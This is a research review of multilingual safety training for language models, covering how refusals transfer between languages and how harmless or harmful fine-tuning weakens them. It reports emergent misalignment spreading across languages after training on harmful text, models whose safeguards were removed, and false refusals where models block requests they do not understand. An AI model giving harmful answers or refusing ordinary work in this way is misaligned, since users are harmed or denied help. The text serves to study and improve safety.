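Training on all 12 languages instead of English alone raised the average rate from 2.52% to 3.52% in the 8B model but lowered it from 5.12% to 0.47% in the 70B model. In the paper's table, the 12-language mix had the highest average of the four mixes at 8B, although it was the best for high-resource languages. This contradicts the statement in the paper's text that the 12-language mix gave the lowest rates at both sizes, which NASK, the Polish institute where two of the authors work, repeats on the project's website.

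The 12-language mix was not the best for the 8B model on two tests of toxic text either, RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts. On RTP-LX, the average rate of toxic text was 0.99% after training in English and 2.23% after training on all 12 languages. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, the mix of high-resource languages did best, at 2.48%, compared with 3.04% for all 12.

Comparing the 12-language mix with single-language training shows interference more clearly, because each language has the same examples of its own in both cases. At 8B, all six low-resource languages were less safe when the model also trained on the other 11. Their average unsafe rate rose from 4.0% to 6.0%, and the Slovak rate rose from 5.00% to 9.23%. The average for high-resource languages fell from 2.3% to 1.1%.

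The number of languages does not seem to explain the smaller model's poor result with the 12-language mix, because the mix without English had 11 languages and almost as many examples, yet its low-resource average was only 2.89%. Adding 2,889 English examples to that mix lowered the smaller model's English rate from 2.50% to 1.21% but raised its low-resource average to 5.98%. In the 70B model, adding the same examples lowered the English rate from 2.36% to zero and the low-resource average from 2.86% to 0.77%. English data thus appears to reduce safety in low-resource languages in the smaller model and improve it in the 70B model.

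The 8B result is hard to reconcile with how well training on English alone worked. It may partly be chance, because the paper gives only one result for each mix, and training the same model again in a different random order could produce somewhat different rates.

### Effects on general ability

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested general knowledge with Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, in nine of the 12 languages and in Chinese and Korean. The scores barely changed. After training on all 12 languages, the average fell from 52.35 to 52.04 in the 8B model and from 72.97 to 72.73 in the 70B model. The largest drop for any language and training mix was 0.74 points, for Lithuanian in the 70B model. Training on English changed each model's average by at most 0.1 points.

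A multiple-choice test can miss damage to a model's writing or its willingness to help, so the researchers also gave the models 50 harmless tasks in each language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning whether they did what the task asked.

After the 70B model was trained on all 12 languages, its fluency improved in ten of them, but its correctness fell from 4.53 to 4.32 in high-resource languages and from 4.15 to 3.31 in low-resource ones. In Latvian, correctness fell from 4.04 to 2.58. This training mix made the model safest, but the paper's summary, which is based on Global MMLU, omits the drop in correctness in low-resource languages.

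False refusals could explain why fluency improved while correctness got worse. A well-written refusal to rephrase a harmless text would score well on fluency and badly on correctness. RefusEU contains no pairs in which the refusal is the rejected answer, so nothing in the data discouraged false refusals. The study did not measure how often they occurred.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In most of the non-English cases, safety training reduced the usefulness of answers more than it did in English, and in many of them it also improved safety less.

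The fluency and correctness scores for the 8B model are less reliable. The starting model's published fluency scores are identical to its correctness scores in all six low-resource languages, which looks like a copying error. Comparisons between training mixes do not use those scores. In low-resource languages, correctness averaged 1.71 after training on all 12 languages and 1.14 after training on English, both very poor.

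The researchers also tried translating each task into English, letting the model answer, and translating the answer back. For the 8B model in low-resource languages, this produced better answers than asking directly, even with Meta's ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Translation made little difference for the 70B model.

### Other explanations for the results

The 12-language set has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of the improvement in the 70B model could come from more training. A run on 34,668 English examples would help separate the effect of more training from that of more languages, but the study doesn't include one.

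The 70B model may also have learned less from each set. The researchers trained both models on each set three times but used twice as much hardware for the 70B model. If every processor worked on its own examples, English training took about 360 update steps at 8B and 180 at 70B, and the 12-language mix took about 4,300 and 2,200. Too few steps could be one reason why English training left the 70B model at 9.06% in low-resource languages and the 8B model at 3.29%. The 8B model's tendency to switch languages could be another.

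The two models differ in origin as well as size. The paper describes both as versions of Llama 3.1, but the 8B model it links to, *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, descends from *Daredevil-8B* (2024), a merger of nine models built on the earlier Llama 3. Meta intended Llama 3 for English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. This might explain why the 8B model switched so easily to a language other than the question's.

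Errors by the two main judges, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, could affect the comparison between languages. Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, none of them in the low-resource group, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. PolyGuard covers 17, including Polish and Czech but not Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested both classifiers on a large set of translated examples. At recognising harmful answers, PolyGuard scored 74 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 scored 66, on a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Differences of one or two percentage points in Latvian are therefore uncertain, but a difference between 6% and 35% in English is much harder to attribute to the judges.

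The starting models were also already unsafe. When a model gives harmful answers to 59% of harmful questions, almost any training on refusals should help, so the improvement in all 132 combinations does not show that adding a language is harmless to a model that already refuses. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites evidence that adding languages can disrupt existing safety. The original Llama models had also learned to refuse before other developers removed this behaviour. Restoring it may take fewer examples, and may work across languages more easily, than teaching it for the first time.

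### The five predictions

The results can be compared with the five predictions from research on translation and pretraining.

1. **Small models should suffer more from added languages.** The averages fit this, since going from English to all 12 languages made the 8B model less safe and the 70B model safer. But the 8B model did best with 11 languages, which a simple shortage of capacity cannot explain, and the two models had different origins. Finished models in the same study offer some indirect support. Qwen2.5-7B had an average ASR of 5.7% in high-resource languages and 16.6% in low-resource ones, while the figures for Qwen2.5-14B were 2.8% and 3.7%. These two models come from the same family, but their safety data may have differed.

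2. **Related languages should help each other more.** This holds for the closest pairs once the general strength of each language is taken into account. It is a smaller effect than the advantage of English, which was a better training language for Czech than either Polish or Slovak was. The experiment can't test the effect of script, because all 12 languages use the Latin alphabet.

3. **Transfer should be asymmetric, but less so between relatives.** The first part has strong support from English and Latvian. English training also left a lower rate in the other language than that language's training left in English in 10 of 11 pairs, with French as the exception. The second part holds for Spanish and Portuguese, where the two rates differ by only 0.14 percentage points. It does not hold more generally. Leaving out English, the average difference between the two directions is 4.3 points for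 languages in the same branch, such as Slavic or Romance, and 4.4 points for other pairs.

4. **Low-resource languages should gain most from high-resource ones.** Training on a high-resource language left an average of 9.6% in low-resource languages, while training on a low-resource language left 12.1% in high-resource ones. Since both groups started near 59%, this is modest support. The 12-language mix points the other way at 8B, where the other languages' examples helped the high-resource group and harmed the low-resource group. No run combined a large amount of English with a small amount of a low-resource language, which would have been the most direct test.

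5. **Recognising harm should transfer better than answering in the right language.** English training of the 8B model fits this well. The average ASR in low-resource languages fell from 58.99% to 3.29%, while the share of answers in the right language fell from 84% to 49%. But German training had a similar effect on answers to German questions, so the loss of language consistency was not simply a failure of transfer. In the 70B model, the prediction fails, because the model kept answering in the right language after English training and had more trouble refusing.

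## Whether training in one language can weaken safety in another

Unlike Krasnodębska and colleagues, most developers start with a model that already refuses harmful requests, and further training can make it refuse fewer of them. The training data might be safety examples, harmless material meant to improve the model's Hindi, or harmful answers chosen by someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

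### Safety data

Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families in English and Italian. Most did worse in Italian. SFT on English safety examples sometimes failed to make a model safer in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian examples did not reliably solve the problem, as bilingual SFT repeatedly did worse than other remedies. Changing the model's written instructions generally helped.

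In the RefusEU experiment, by contrast, English examples sharply lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in Italian. That experiment used DPO on a model without refusals, whereas Wu and Brandao used SFT on ordinary models. Either difference could explain why the results diverge.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results for individual languages in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. They trained several models on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in those four languages and six others, including Swahili and Javanese. The table shows the ASR on two sets of harmful requests, MultiJail and PKU-SafeRLHF. ORPO is a method that, like DPO, learns from preferred and rejected answers.

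| Model and training | MultiJail: ten languages | Swahili | Javanese | PKU-SafeRLHF: ten languages | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 21.7% | 94.9% | 19.7% | 22.1% | 97.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 17.1% | 96.2% | 35.9% | 19.0% | 97.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 21.2% | 69.5% | 39.4% | 15.8% | 65.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 8.5% | 50.8% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 33.6% | 5.6% |
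| Llama-3-8B, ORPO | 11.1% | 77.5% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 72.8% | 2.6% |

Whether training made Qwen less safe in Javanese depended on the benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning made the model safer on average but nearly doubled its attack success rate in Javanese on MultiJail, a rise too large to be chance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Javanese rate fell slightly. Six preference methods, including DPO, also raised the Javanese rate on MultiJail, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and lowered it on PKU-SafeRLHF, by 1 to 5 points.

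The ORPO result for Llama is more consistent. On both tests the model became almost completely safe in Javanese and less safe in Swahili, although the training data contained neither language. The amount of pretraining text can't easily explain this difference, since both languages are low-resource.

Qwen's Swahili figures are harder to interpret because Qin and colleagues counted invalid answers as failures. After they trained Qwen with their own method, its ASR in Swahili on MultiJail was 63.8%, with invalid answers accounting for 57.1 points and unsafe answers for 6.7. They report that invalid answers were negligible in other models and languages, so the rises in Javanese for Qwen and in Swahili for Llama probably reflect more harmful answers.

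*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* reports a similar case. A preference method called MPO reduced the number of unsafe answers from Llama-3.2-1B in seven languages but raised it in Hebrew, from 109 to 135 out of 313. An average over the eight languages would show only an improvement.

Safety training can also damage a model's general ability in many languages at once. SFT cut Llama-3-8B's score on MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, from 48.2 to 17.7, which is worse than random guessing among four answers. Its score on mathematics problems fell from 56.0 to 20.8. The low attack success rates in the table came with these losses. Qwen lost only about five points on general knowledge after SFT and did better at mathematics.

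Qin and colleagues' method avoided most of this damage. It uses two copies of the same model. One copy receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example, along with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The other copy receives only the Bengali request and learns to match the first copy's word probabilities. The best version of this method lowered Llama's average ASR on MultiJail to 2.0% and left its general knowledge score at 48.2. When the researchers gave the first copy ready-made refusals instead, the general knowledge score dropped to 18.6. Since the languages were the same in both cases, the drop must have come from what the model learned to imitate, not from the mixture of languages.

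### Harmless data

Safety can weaken even when the new training data has nothing to do with safety. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) reports this in models trained on new languages, including invented ones, using only harmless examples. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites evidence that safety tuning mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which often determine whether the model refuses or begins to help. This may explain the weakening, because training only on helpful answers would make helpful openings more likely, with no refusals in the data to counteract this.

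Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, compared languages directly. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 ordinary English requests with answers, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then trained LoRA adapters on one language at a time for six models:

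- Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters
- Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion
- Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion

The researchers trained each model on each language six times, three times with one pass through the data and three times with three passes, which produced 324 models. The six original models and 27 runs at other settings brought the total to 357. The researchers gave the models 440 harmful requests in English, and models trained on another language also received the same requests in that language. Native speakers corrected the translations.

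The next table shows the ASR on the English requests for the smallest model in each family. Strength is the factor that multiplies an adapter's changes to the model. The main experiment used a strength of 8, and a gentler version used 2.

| Model | Strength | Before training | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 2 | 30.2% | 44.1% | 36.8% | 44.8% |
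| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 34.5% | 35.0% | 42.1% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 83.2% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Training Gemma-3-1B on harmless Hindi examples more than doubled the rate at which it gave harmful answers in English. Harmless English examples raised the rate nearly as much, so the language of the data explains only part of the increase. In Llama, language explains most of the increase. At the higher strength, English examples added 4 points and Hindi examples added 16. When asked for a covert place in London to commit a murder, Llama-3.2-1B refused in all three runs after English training but answered in all three after Chinese training.

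By contrast, Qwen3-0.6B's attack success rate fell by more than half after Hindi training. The model also became less willing or able to carry out harmless tasks, so the drop is not good evidence of better safety. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training was breaking the model. In a separate trial with five passes through the data, attack success rates often fell to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly.

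The larger models changed less in English. Llama-3.2-3B became less safe in English after training in any of the nine languages. Gemma-3-4B barely changed in English after English training and generally became safer in English after training in other languages. But the Gemma versions became much less safe in the languages of their training data. After Portuguese training, the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. This increase shows damage within one language, not interference between two. A developer who tested that model only in English would probably have concluded that it had become safer.

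Some of the rise in ASR within a language could come from better comprehension. Before training, the models usually had a lower ASR in other languages than in English, and a model that learns to write a language better may start to give usable answers where it previously gave garbled ones. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* also found muddled answers that could pass as safe. Before any further training, Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, refused only 66% of harmful prompts that mixed two languages, but a safe-or-unsafe test would have rated 96% of its answers safe. Better comprehension seems a more plausible explanation for Irish or Tagalog than for Portuguese, which has plenty of text online.

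Translation errors also affect the Irish results. Native speakers who checked a tenth of the training data judged 17% of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. The researchers also translated non-English answers into English before scoring them, and only 74% of the Irish and Tagalog answers they checked were translated accurately.

#### General ability as a warning sign

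Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship across models between safety and scores on a short general knowledge test, so a drop in the score is not a reliable sign that a model has become less safe. Versions of Gemma-3-1B with higher scores complied with more harmful requests, while Llama-3.2-1B complied with more as its score fell. In Qwen and Gemma-3-4B, compliance generally fell while scores held steady or rose.

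The amount of text in the training language also did not predict the damage in English. None of the six correlations was statistically significant, though with only nine languages per model, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. When the researchers tested the models in the training language instead, the two smallest Llama and Gemma models showed larger relative rises in languages with more text, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.70.

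#### Changes inside the models

To look for a cause, the researchers used 44 harmful and 44 harmless English prompts to find the direction inside each model that separates the two kinds, much as in the African-language study. They measured how far training moved this direction in a layer about 80% of the way through the network.

English data moved the direction furthest in five of the six models, yet the models trained on English often stayed closest to their original attack success rate (ASR). In both Llama models, ASR rose most when the direction moved least. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, refusals increased when the direction moved a little, and ASR stayed closer to its original value when the direction moved further. The other two models showed no consistent pattern.

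Hawkins and colleagues propose that when a small change leaves the models uncertain, Llama tends to comply and the other model families tend to refuse. A simpler possibility is that the changes differ in direction. Under the gradient rule, the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size, and distance measures only size. A large change that leaves the boundary between harmful and harmless requests intact could do less damage than a small one that alters it.

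#### Which harmless examples do the damage

The content of harmless training data affects safety, as does its language. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built a filter that ranks examples by how closely their internal representations resemble those of unsafe answers. They applied it to the Aya Dataset, which contains 204,000 ordinary requests and answers in 65 languages, and to a second collection that its makers had labelled safe. They trained four models on the lowest-ranked fifth of the examples. On average across all the tests, these models gave 61% fewer harmful answers than models trained on random examples.

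The highest-ranked examples often described disasters, crime or violence in fiction, or contained alarming words in an innocent context. In all four models, training on them led to many more unsafe answers than training on the lowest-ranked ones. Comparing trained models with each other measures the effect of choosing one set of harmless examples over another, not the total damage done by training. Still, the results suggest that two translated data sets of equal size could affect safety differently because of a few stories in one of them. Hawkins and colleagues largely avoided this problem by translating the same examples into every language.

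### Harmful data

The clearest evidence that safety damage can spread between languages comes from deliberately harmful training. Poppi and colleagues (2025) found that such training in one language also broke down refusals in others. Hawkins and colleagues extend their work.

Training a model on something narrow and harmful can make it misbehave broadly, even on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure computer code may give violent advice in answer to an unrelated question. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* examined whether such misbehaviour crosses languages. The researchers trained Tiny Aya models, which have 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

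Misbehaviour appeared in all eight languages, including the seven not used in training, but to differing degrees. The researchers found what appears to be a shared direction for misbehaviour inside the network. Misbehaviour transferred most to the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with that direction. Similarly, English safety training helps most in languages closely linked to English inside the model.

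### Why sharing can cause losses

These findings are compatible with the view that languages share a safety mechanism. If several languages depend on the same parameters for refusals, damage to those parameters should affect all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that suppressing shared neurons did lower safety in several languages at once.

The gradient rule leads to the same conclusion. Let gₛ and gₜ be the gradients of the refusal loss in English and Spanish, and suppose that harmful English training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to safety tuning:

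θ′ = θ + ηgₛ

Lₜ(θ′) − Lₜ(θ) ≈ +η(gₛ · gₜ)

In the earlier example, a step lowered the loss in the other language by 0.05, so the reverse step would raise it by about 0.05. Training on real harmful data will not exactly reverse the effect of safety training, but the closer it comes to doing so, the more harmful English data should weaken safety in the languages that English safety data helps.

Training on harmless data, by contrast, can raise or lower the refusal loss in either language. If h is the gradient for ordinary Hindi answers, one step on them changes the refusal loss by −η(h · g_en) in English and −η(h · g_hi) in Hindi, where g_en and g_hi are the gradients of the two refusal losses. The purpose of the data doesn't determine the sign of either product, and the signs can differ between languages and between models, as Hawkins and colleagues observed.

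Portuguese training made Gemma-3-4B less safe in Portuguese but generally left it no worse in English. A single shared mechanism could not explain this, so at least part of the mechanism must be specific to a language or a group of languages. Two sets of internal measurements support this conclusion. Ifebi and colleagues found five directions in a model's internal activity that contribute to refusals, but only the main one worked across languages. The others had almost no effect or the opposite effect in other languages and seemed to be specific to particular families of scripts. The researchers warn that changing a model along these secondary directions may weaken its safety outside English.

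This could explain a case like Hebrew, which has its own script. It fits Javanese less well, because the Javanese test requests and the English safety data both use the Latin alphabet, so something other than script must have caused the loss in Qwen.

Li and colleagues found the same mix of shared and separate parts when they compared layers. They made each layer's contribution slightly stronger, then slightly weaker, and counted how many of 2,000 harmful requests in each of 18 languages still got a safe answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, one layer near the start of the network mattered in many languages. Other layers mattered mainly in Japanese and Korean, or mainly in Dutch. Training that disturbs the shared layer could therefore weaken safety in many languages. If it disturbs one of the other layers, the effect might go unnoticed unless someone tests in a language that relies on that layer.

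### Larger models

Most of the evidence on harmless data comes from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters changed less than the smallest ones. The doubling of the attack success rate in Gemma-3-1B is therefore a poor guide to how much a model a hundred times larger would change.

But the effect also appears in models somewhat larger than 4 billion parameters. Hawkins and colleagues repeated part of the experiment at the gentler strength with Llama-3.1-8B and with Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, using English and Hindi data. Llama again became less safe in English, and Qwen again gave fewer harmful answers. In this larger Llama, English data reduced safety more than Hindi data did, the reverse of the result at 1 billion parameters. A model family may therefore keep its general tendency at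 larger sizes even if the ranking of languages changes.

Choosing harmless data carefully still made a large difference at 32 billion parameters. On one test, Qwen3-32B gave 3,930 harmful answers after training on random examples from the Aya Dataset and 1,922 after training on examples that Li and colleagues selected. The 8-billion-parameter version gave 3,874 after training on random examples, so the larger model was no safer on that test. On two other tests, the larger model gave 41% and 33% fewer harmful answers than the smaller one, though it may have been safer before this training.

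Some evidence suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. *SafeAnchor* cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further training pulls a model back towards its behaviour before safety tuning, and that this pull is stronger in larger models. After training on insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also showed stronger emergent misalignment than the less capable GPT-4o. Neither result concerns transfer between languages.

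A larger model should lose less safety where languages compete for parameters, as the 12-language mix in the RefusEU experiment suggested. But it has no obvious protection against damage to a refusal mechanism that several languages share, and the damage might spread further if a larger model shares more between languages. The experiments on small models give good reason to test models above 32 billion parameters for safety in several languages after any further training, but they don't show which languages will become less safe or by how much.

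## How much safety data to use, and in which languages

The simplest way to make a model safe in several languages is to train it on one mixture of examples in those languages. The main alternative is to train separate models and merge them. Developers who mix data must decide how much of each language to include and how many ordinary examples to add to keep the model useful. Good safe answers are hard to obtain in many languages, so two methods from 2026 use only translated requests.

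### Dividing the data between languages

Developers usually have many more examples in English than in a language like Swahili. If they draw training examples at random from the whole collection, the model rarely sees Swahili. Temperature sampling corrects this by drawing from language l with probability

p_l = D_l^(1/T) / Σ_k D_k^(1/T)

D_l is the number of examples in language l, the sum runs over all the languages, and T is the temperature. At T = 1, each language keeps its original share of the data. Higher temperatures make the shares more equal. For example, a language with 90 times as many examples as another appears only 90^(1/T) times as often.

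Suppose a developer has 90,000 English examples, 9,000 Spanish and 1,000 Swahili, and draws 100,000 times.

| T | English | Spanish | Swahili | Times the model sees each Swahili example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 7 |
| 5 | 49% | 31% | 20% | 20 |
| 100 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

At T = 5, English appears only about 2.5 times as often as Swahili. But the model trains on about 49,000 English examples instead of 90,000, and on the same 1,000 Swahili examples so often that it may memorise them.

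Arivazhagan and colleagues compared three sampling temperatures in their translation model for 102 languages. (Their paper prints the exponent as T, but its description of T = 100 as nearly equal sampling fits only 1/T.) For translation out of English, the 25 languages with the least data scored 6.24 BLEU at T = 1, barely half the score of separate models, but 12.75 at T = 5 and 12.87 at T = 100. The 25 languages with the most data scored 28.63, 28.03 and 27.20 at the same three temperatures. Raising T from 1 to 5 therefore gave the languages with the least data nearly all the improvement they got at T = 100, while lowering scores for the languages with the most data less than half as much.

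Many later translation projects adopted T = 5, but it may be too high for larger models. Shaham and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5 on 15 languages. In their smallest model, with 11 million parameters, the average score rose from 13.3 at T = 1 to 15.6 at T = 5. In the largest, with 704 million, it was 21.6 at T = 1, 22.1 at T = 2 and 21.4 at T = 5. Raising T from 2 to 5 in that model lowered the score for Czech, which had the most data, from 23.0 to 21.9, and for Hindi, which had little, from 14.2 to 13.6.

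None of the safety experiments discussed here varied T. In most of them, the researchers generated or translated the same number of examples for every language, so changing T would not have changed the mix. T matters when a developer adds examples written by local experts, because some languages will have few of them. For a large model, the translation results suggest trying T = 1 or 2 before 5. This is only an inference, because a model may need more or fewer repetitions to learn a refusal than to learn a translation.

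### Mixing safety data with ordinary data

Temperature sampling divides the safety data between languages, but it doesn't determine how much of the training set should be safety data. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared three proportions of safety data by training a version of Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic.

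Native speakers wrote roughly 900 harmful requests per language. The researchers took 100 of these in each language and had a model write variations on them. Two models then answered every variation, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety pairs, or about 900 per language. The three training sets were

- 60,000 ordinary pairs and no safety data
- 30,000 ordinary pairs and the 5,457 safety pairs, which made up 15% of the set
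- the safety pairs alone

The researchers expected the last set to damage general quality, so their main results come from the 15% mix. SFT on the preferred answers reduced harmful answers by 56.6%. In GPT-4's comparisons of answers to ordinary requests, the trained model beat the original 67.4% of the time. DPO after SFT reduced harmful answers by 54.7% and won 71% of the comparisons. DPO without SFT reduced them by less and won only 48% of the comparisons.

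So the same training run can make a model safer in six languages and better at answering ordinary requests. But the gain in quality may have come entirely from the 30,000 ordinary pairs, and the safety pairs may have reduced it. All the trained models were also worse than the original at translation. The researchers tested only one share of safety data between none and all, so it's unclear whether 5% would have been enough or 30% would have been better.

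Harmful answers to requests written by native speakers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the method helps most in languages that were underrepresented in the original training data.

These percentages are based on GPT-4's judgements, and native speakers were much stricter. In a sample of the original model's answers, GPT-4 judged 30.8% harmful, while native speakers judged 56.7% harmful. After SFT, both found far fewer harmful answers, but GPT-4 still judged 11.2% harmful and native speakers 25.6%.

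There is little evidence on how many safety examples each language needs. The RefusEU experiment used 2,889 pairs per language, and the two methods that rely on translated requests used about 2,800 requests. None of these studies tested whether a few hundred would have worked as well.

### Harms that differ between countries

Aakanksha and colleagues also asked the native speakers to label each request as a global or a local harm. People everywhere recognise a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide. A local harm takes cultural knowledge to recognise. For example, one Filipino request asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group, should not receive an education. About a third of the requests were local.

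They then trained separate models on safety data about global harms, local harms or both, keeping the share of safety data at 15%. The table shows the ASR after SFT and DPO. The original model's figures are calculated from the published reductions.

| Safety data | Global harms | Local harms |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 36% | about 26% |
| Global only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Local only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
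| Both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

Training on global harms alone removed 59% of the harmful answers to local requests. This suggests that a model can learn to handle some local harms without local examples, although local examples worked better.

It is harder to explain why local examples also worked better against global harms, or why adding global examples to the local ones made the model less safe. With SFT alone, the three data sets gave similar results, between 11.0% and 12.7% for global harms and between 10.5% and 11.4% for local ones. The advantage of local data therefore depends mostly on the DPO stage, and it might not appear if the experiment were repeated. In French, the model trained on both kinds of harm gave more harmful answers to local requests than the original model did.

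This experiment tested transfer between kinds of harm rather than between languages, because the safety data covered all six languages. It doesn't show whether training on English examples of global harms would protect Hindi speakers from local harms.

### Making translations look alike inside the model

Safe answers in many languages are not especially expensive to generate. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating their training answers with GPT-4o at $650 for SFT and $1,200 for preference pairs. Quality is a bigger problem than cost, because a model that writes poorly in a language such as Swahili also writes poor refusals in it.

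*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs answers only in English. The method trains the model on English safety examples with a standard technique such as DPO, and adds a second loss that makes the model represent a request and its translations similarly. If the model represents a Kurdish request much like its English version, what it learned about the English one should also apply to the Kurdish one.

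To calculate this loss, they put one request through the model in m languages. For each language they take the list of numbers that represents the request in the last layer, pass it through a small trainable layer, and scale the result to length 1. They place the m lists side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ, which measure how much the lists extend along each of several perpendicular directions. If all the lists lie along one line, σ₁ is √m and the others are zero. The consistency loss is

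L_cons = −log( e^(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ e^(σⱼ/τ) )

It is small when σ₁ is much larger than the other singular values. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference and has nothing to do with the sampling temperature T. The model trains on the sum

L_total = L_align + λ·L_cons

where L_align is the ordinary loss on English examples and λ sets the weight of the consistency loss.

For two languages, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), where c is the cosine similarity of the two lists. If English and Kurdish start with a similarity of 0.2, the singular values are 1.10 and 0.89, and the loss is 0.31 with τ = 0.2. If training raises the similarity to 0.9, the singular values become 1.38 and 0.32, and the loss drops to 0.005. A similarity of −0.9 would give the same low loss, because lists that point in opposite directions also lie along one line. This does not seem to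 have happened, as the similarities after training were high for all the languages.

The researchers used 2,835 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and translated only the requests into nine languages. The table shows the share of safe answers to 180 test requests, so higher is better here.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: original | English DPO | With consistency loss | Gemma-2-9B: original | English DPO | With consistency loss |
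|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 95.0% |
| Average of ten | 59.6% | 66.4% | 95.9% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 96.8% |

English DPO alone made Qwen somewhat safer and left Gemma's average unchanged. With the consistency loss added, both models gave at least 91% safe answers in every language. Safety also improved in languages that were not in the training data. On MultiJail, Qwen's average attack success rate in Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with English DPO alone, and to 0.5% with the consistency loss added.

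English DPO alone raised the average by 16 points in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 10 points in one with 3 billion and 7 points in one with 7 billion. Bu and colleagues suggest that small models rely more on representations shared across languages, while larger ones develop more specialised representations. A simple shortage of capacity would not explain why the smaller models gained more.

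The Swahili improvement needs careful interpretation. Before training, Qwen gave safe answers to only 6.1% of the Swahili requests in the table, yet its ASR in Swahili on MultiJail was 30.8%. Qin and colleagues, who count invalid answers as failures, measured 99% for the same model on the same requests. The two studies nearly agree on Bengali, with 33.0% and 34.9%. So most of Qwen's original failures in Swahili were probably garbled or irrelevant answers rather than useful help with harmful requests.

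Some of the safe answers after training may also be of little use. Bu and colleagues report that in low-resource languages the model often answers in English, and that it tends to block harmful requests because it is unsure what they mean. A model that refuses whatever it doesn't understand would score well in the table but be useless to Kurdish speakers. They did not measure false refusals.

#### The cost to general ability

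General knowledge scores hardly changed in English, but in other languages Qwen's average fell from 55.2 to 52.7, while Gemma's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. Forcing the representations together more strictly, by directly maximising the similarity of every pair of languages, made Qwen slightly safer, with 98.1% of its answers safe, but lowered its knowledge score much further, to 45.9. Applying the loss to a layer somewhat before the last one gave a better balance between safety and knowledge.

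Poor translations had a similar effect. When the researchers damaged 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting unrelated text, safety stayed at 96.6%, but the general knowledge score dropped to 45.8. A developer who checked only safety would not notice the bad translations.

### Letting the model teach itself

Qin and colleagues' self-distillation does not need safe answers even in English. The copy of the model that sees the English translation is the teacher, and the copy that learns to match its probabilities is the student. The student's loss is

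L = (1/n) Σₜ wₜ · KL(p_S ‖ p_T)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the possible tokens at position t. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are:

KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σᵥ p_S(v) · log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

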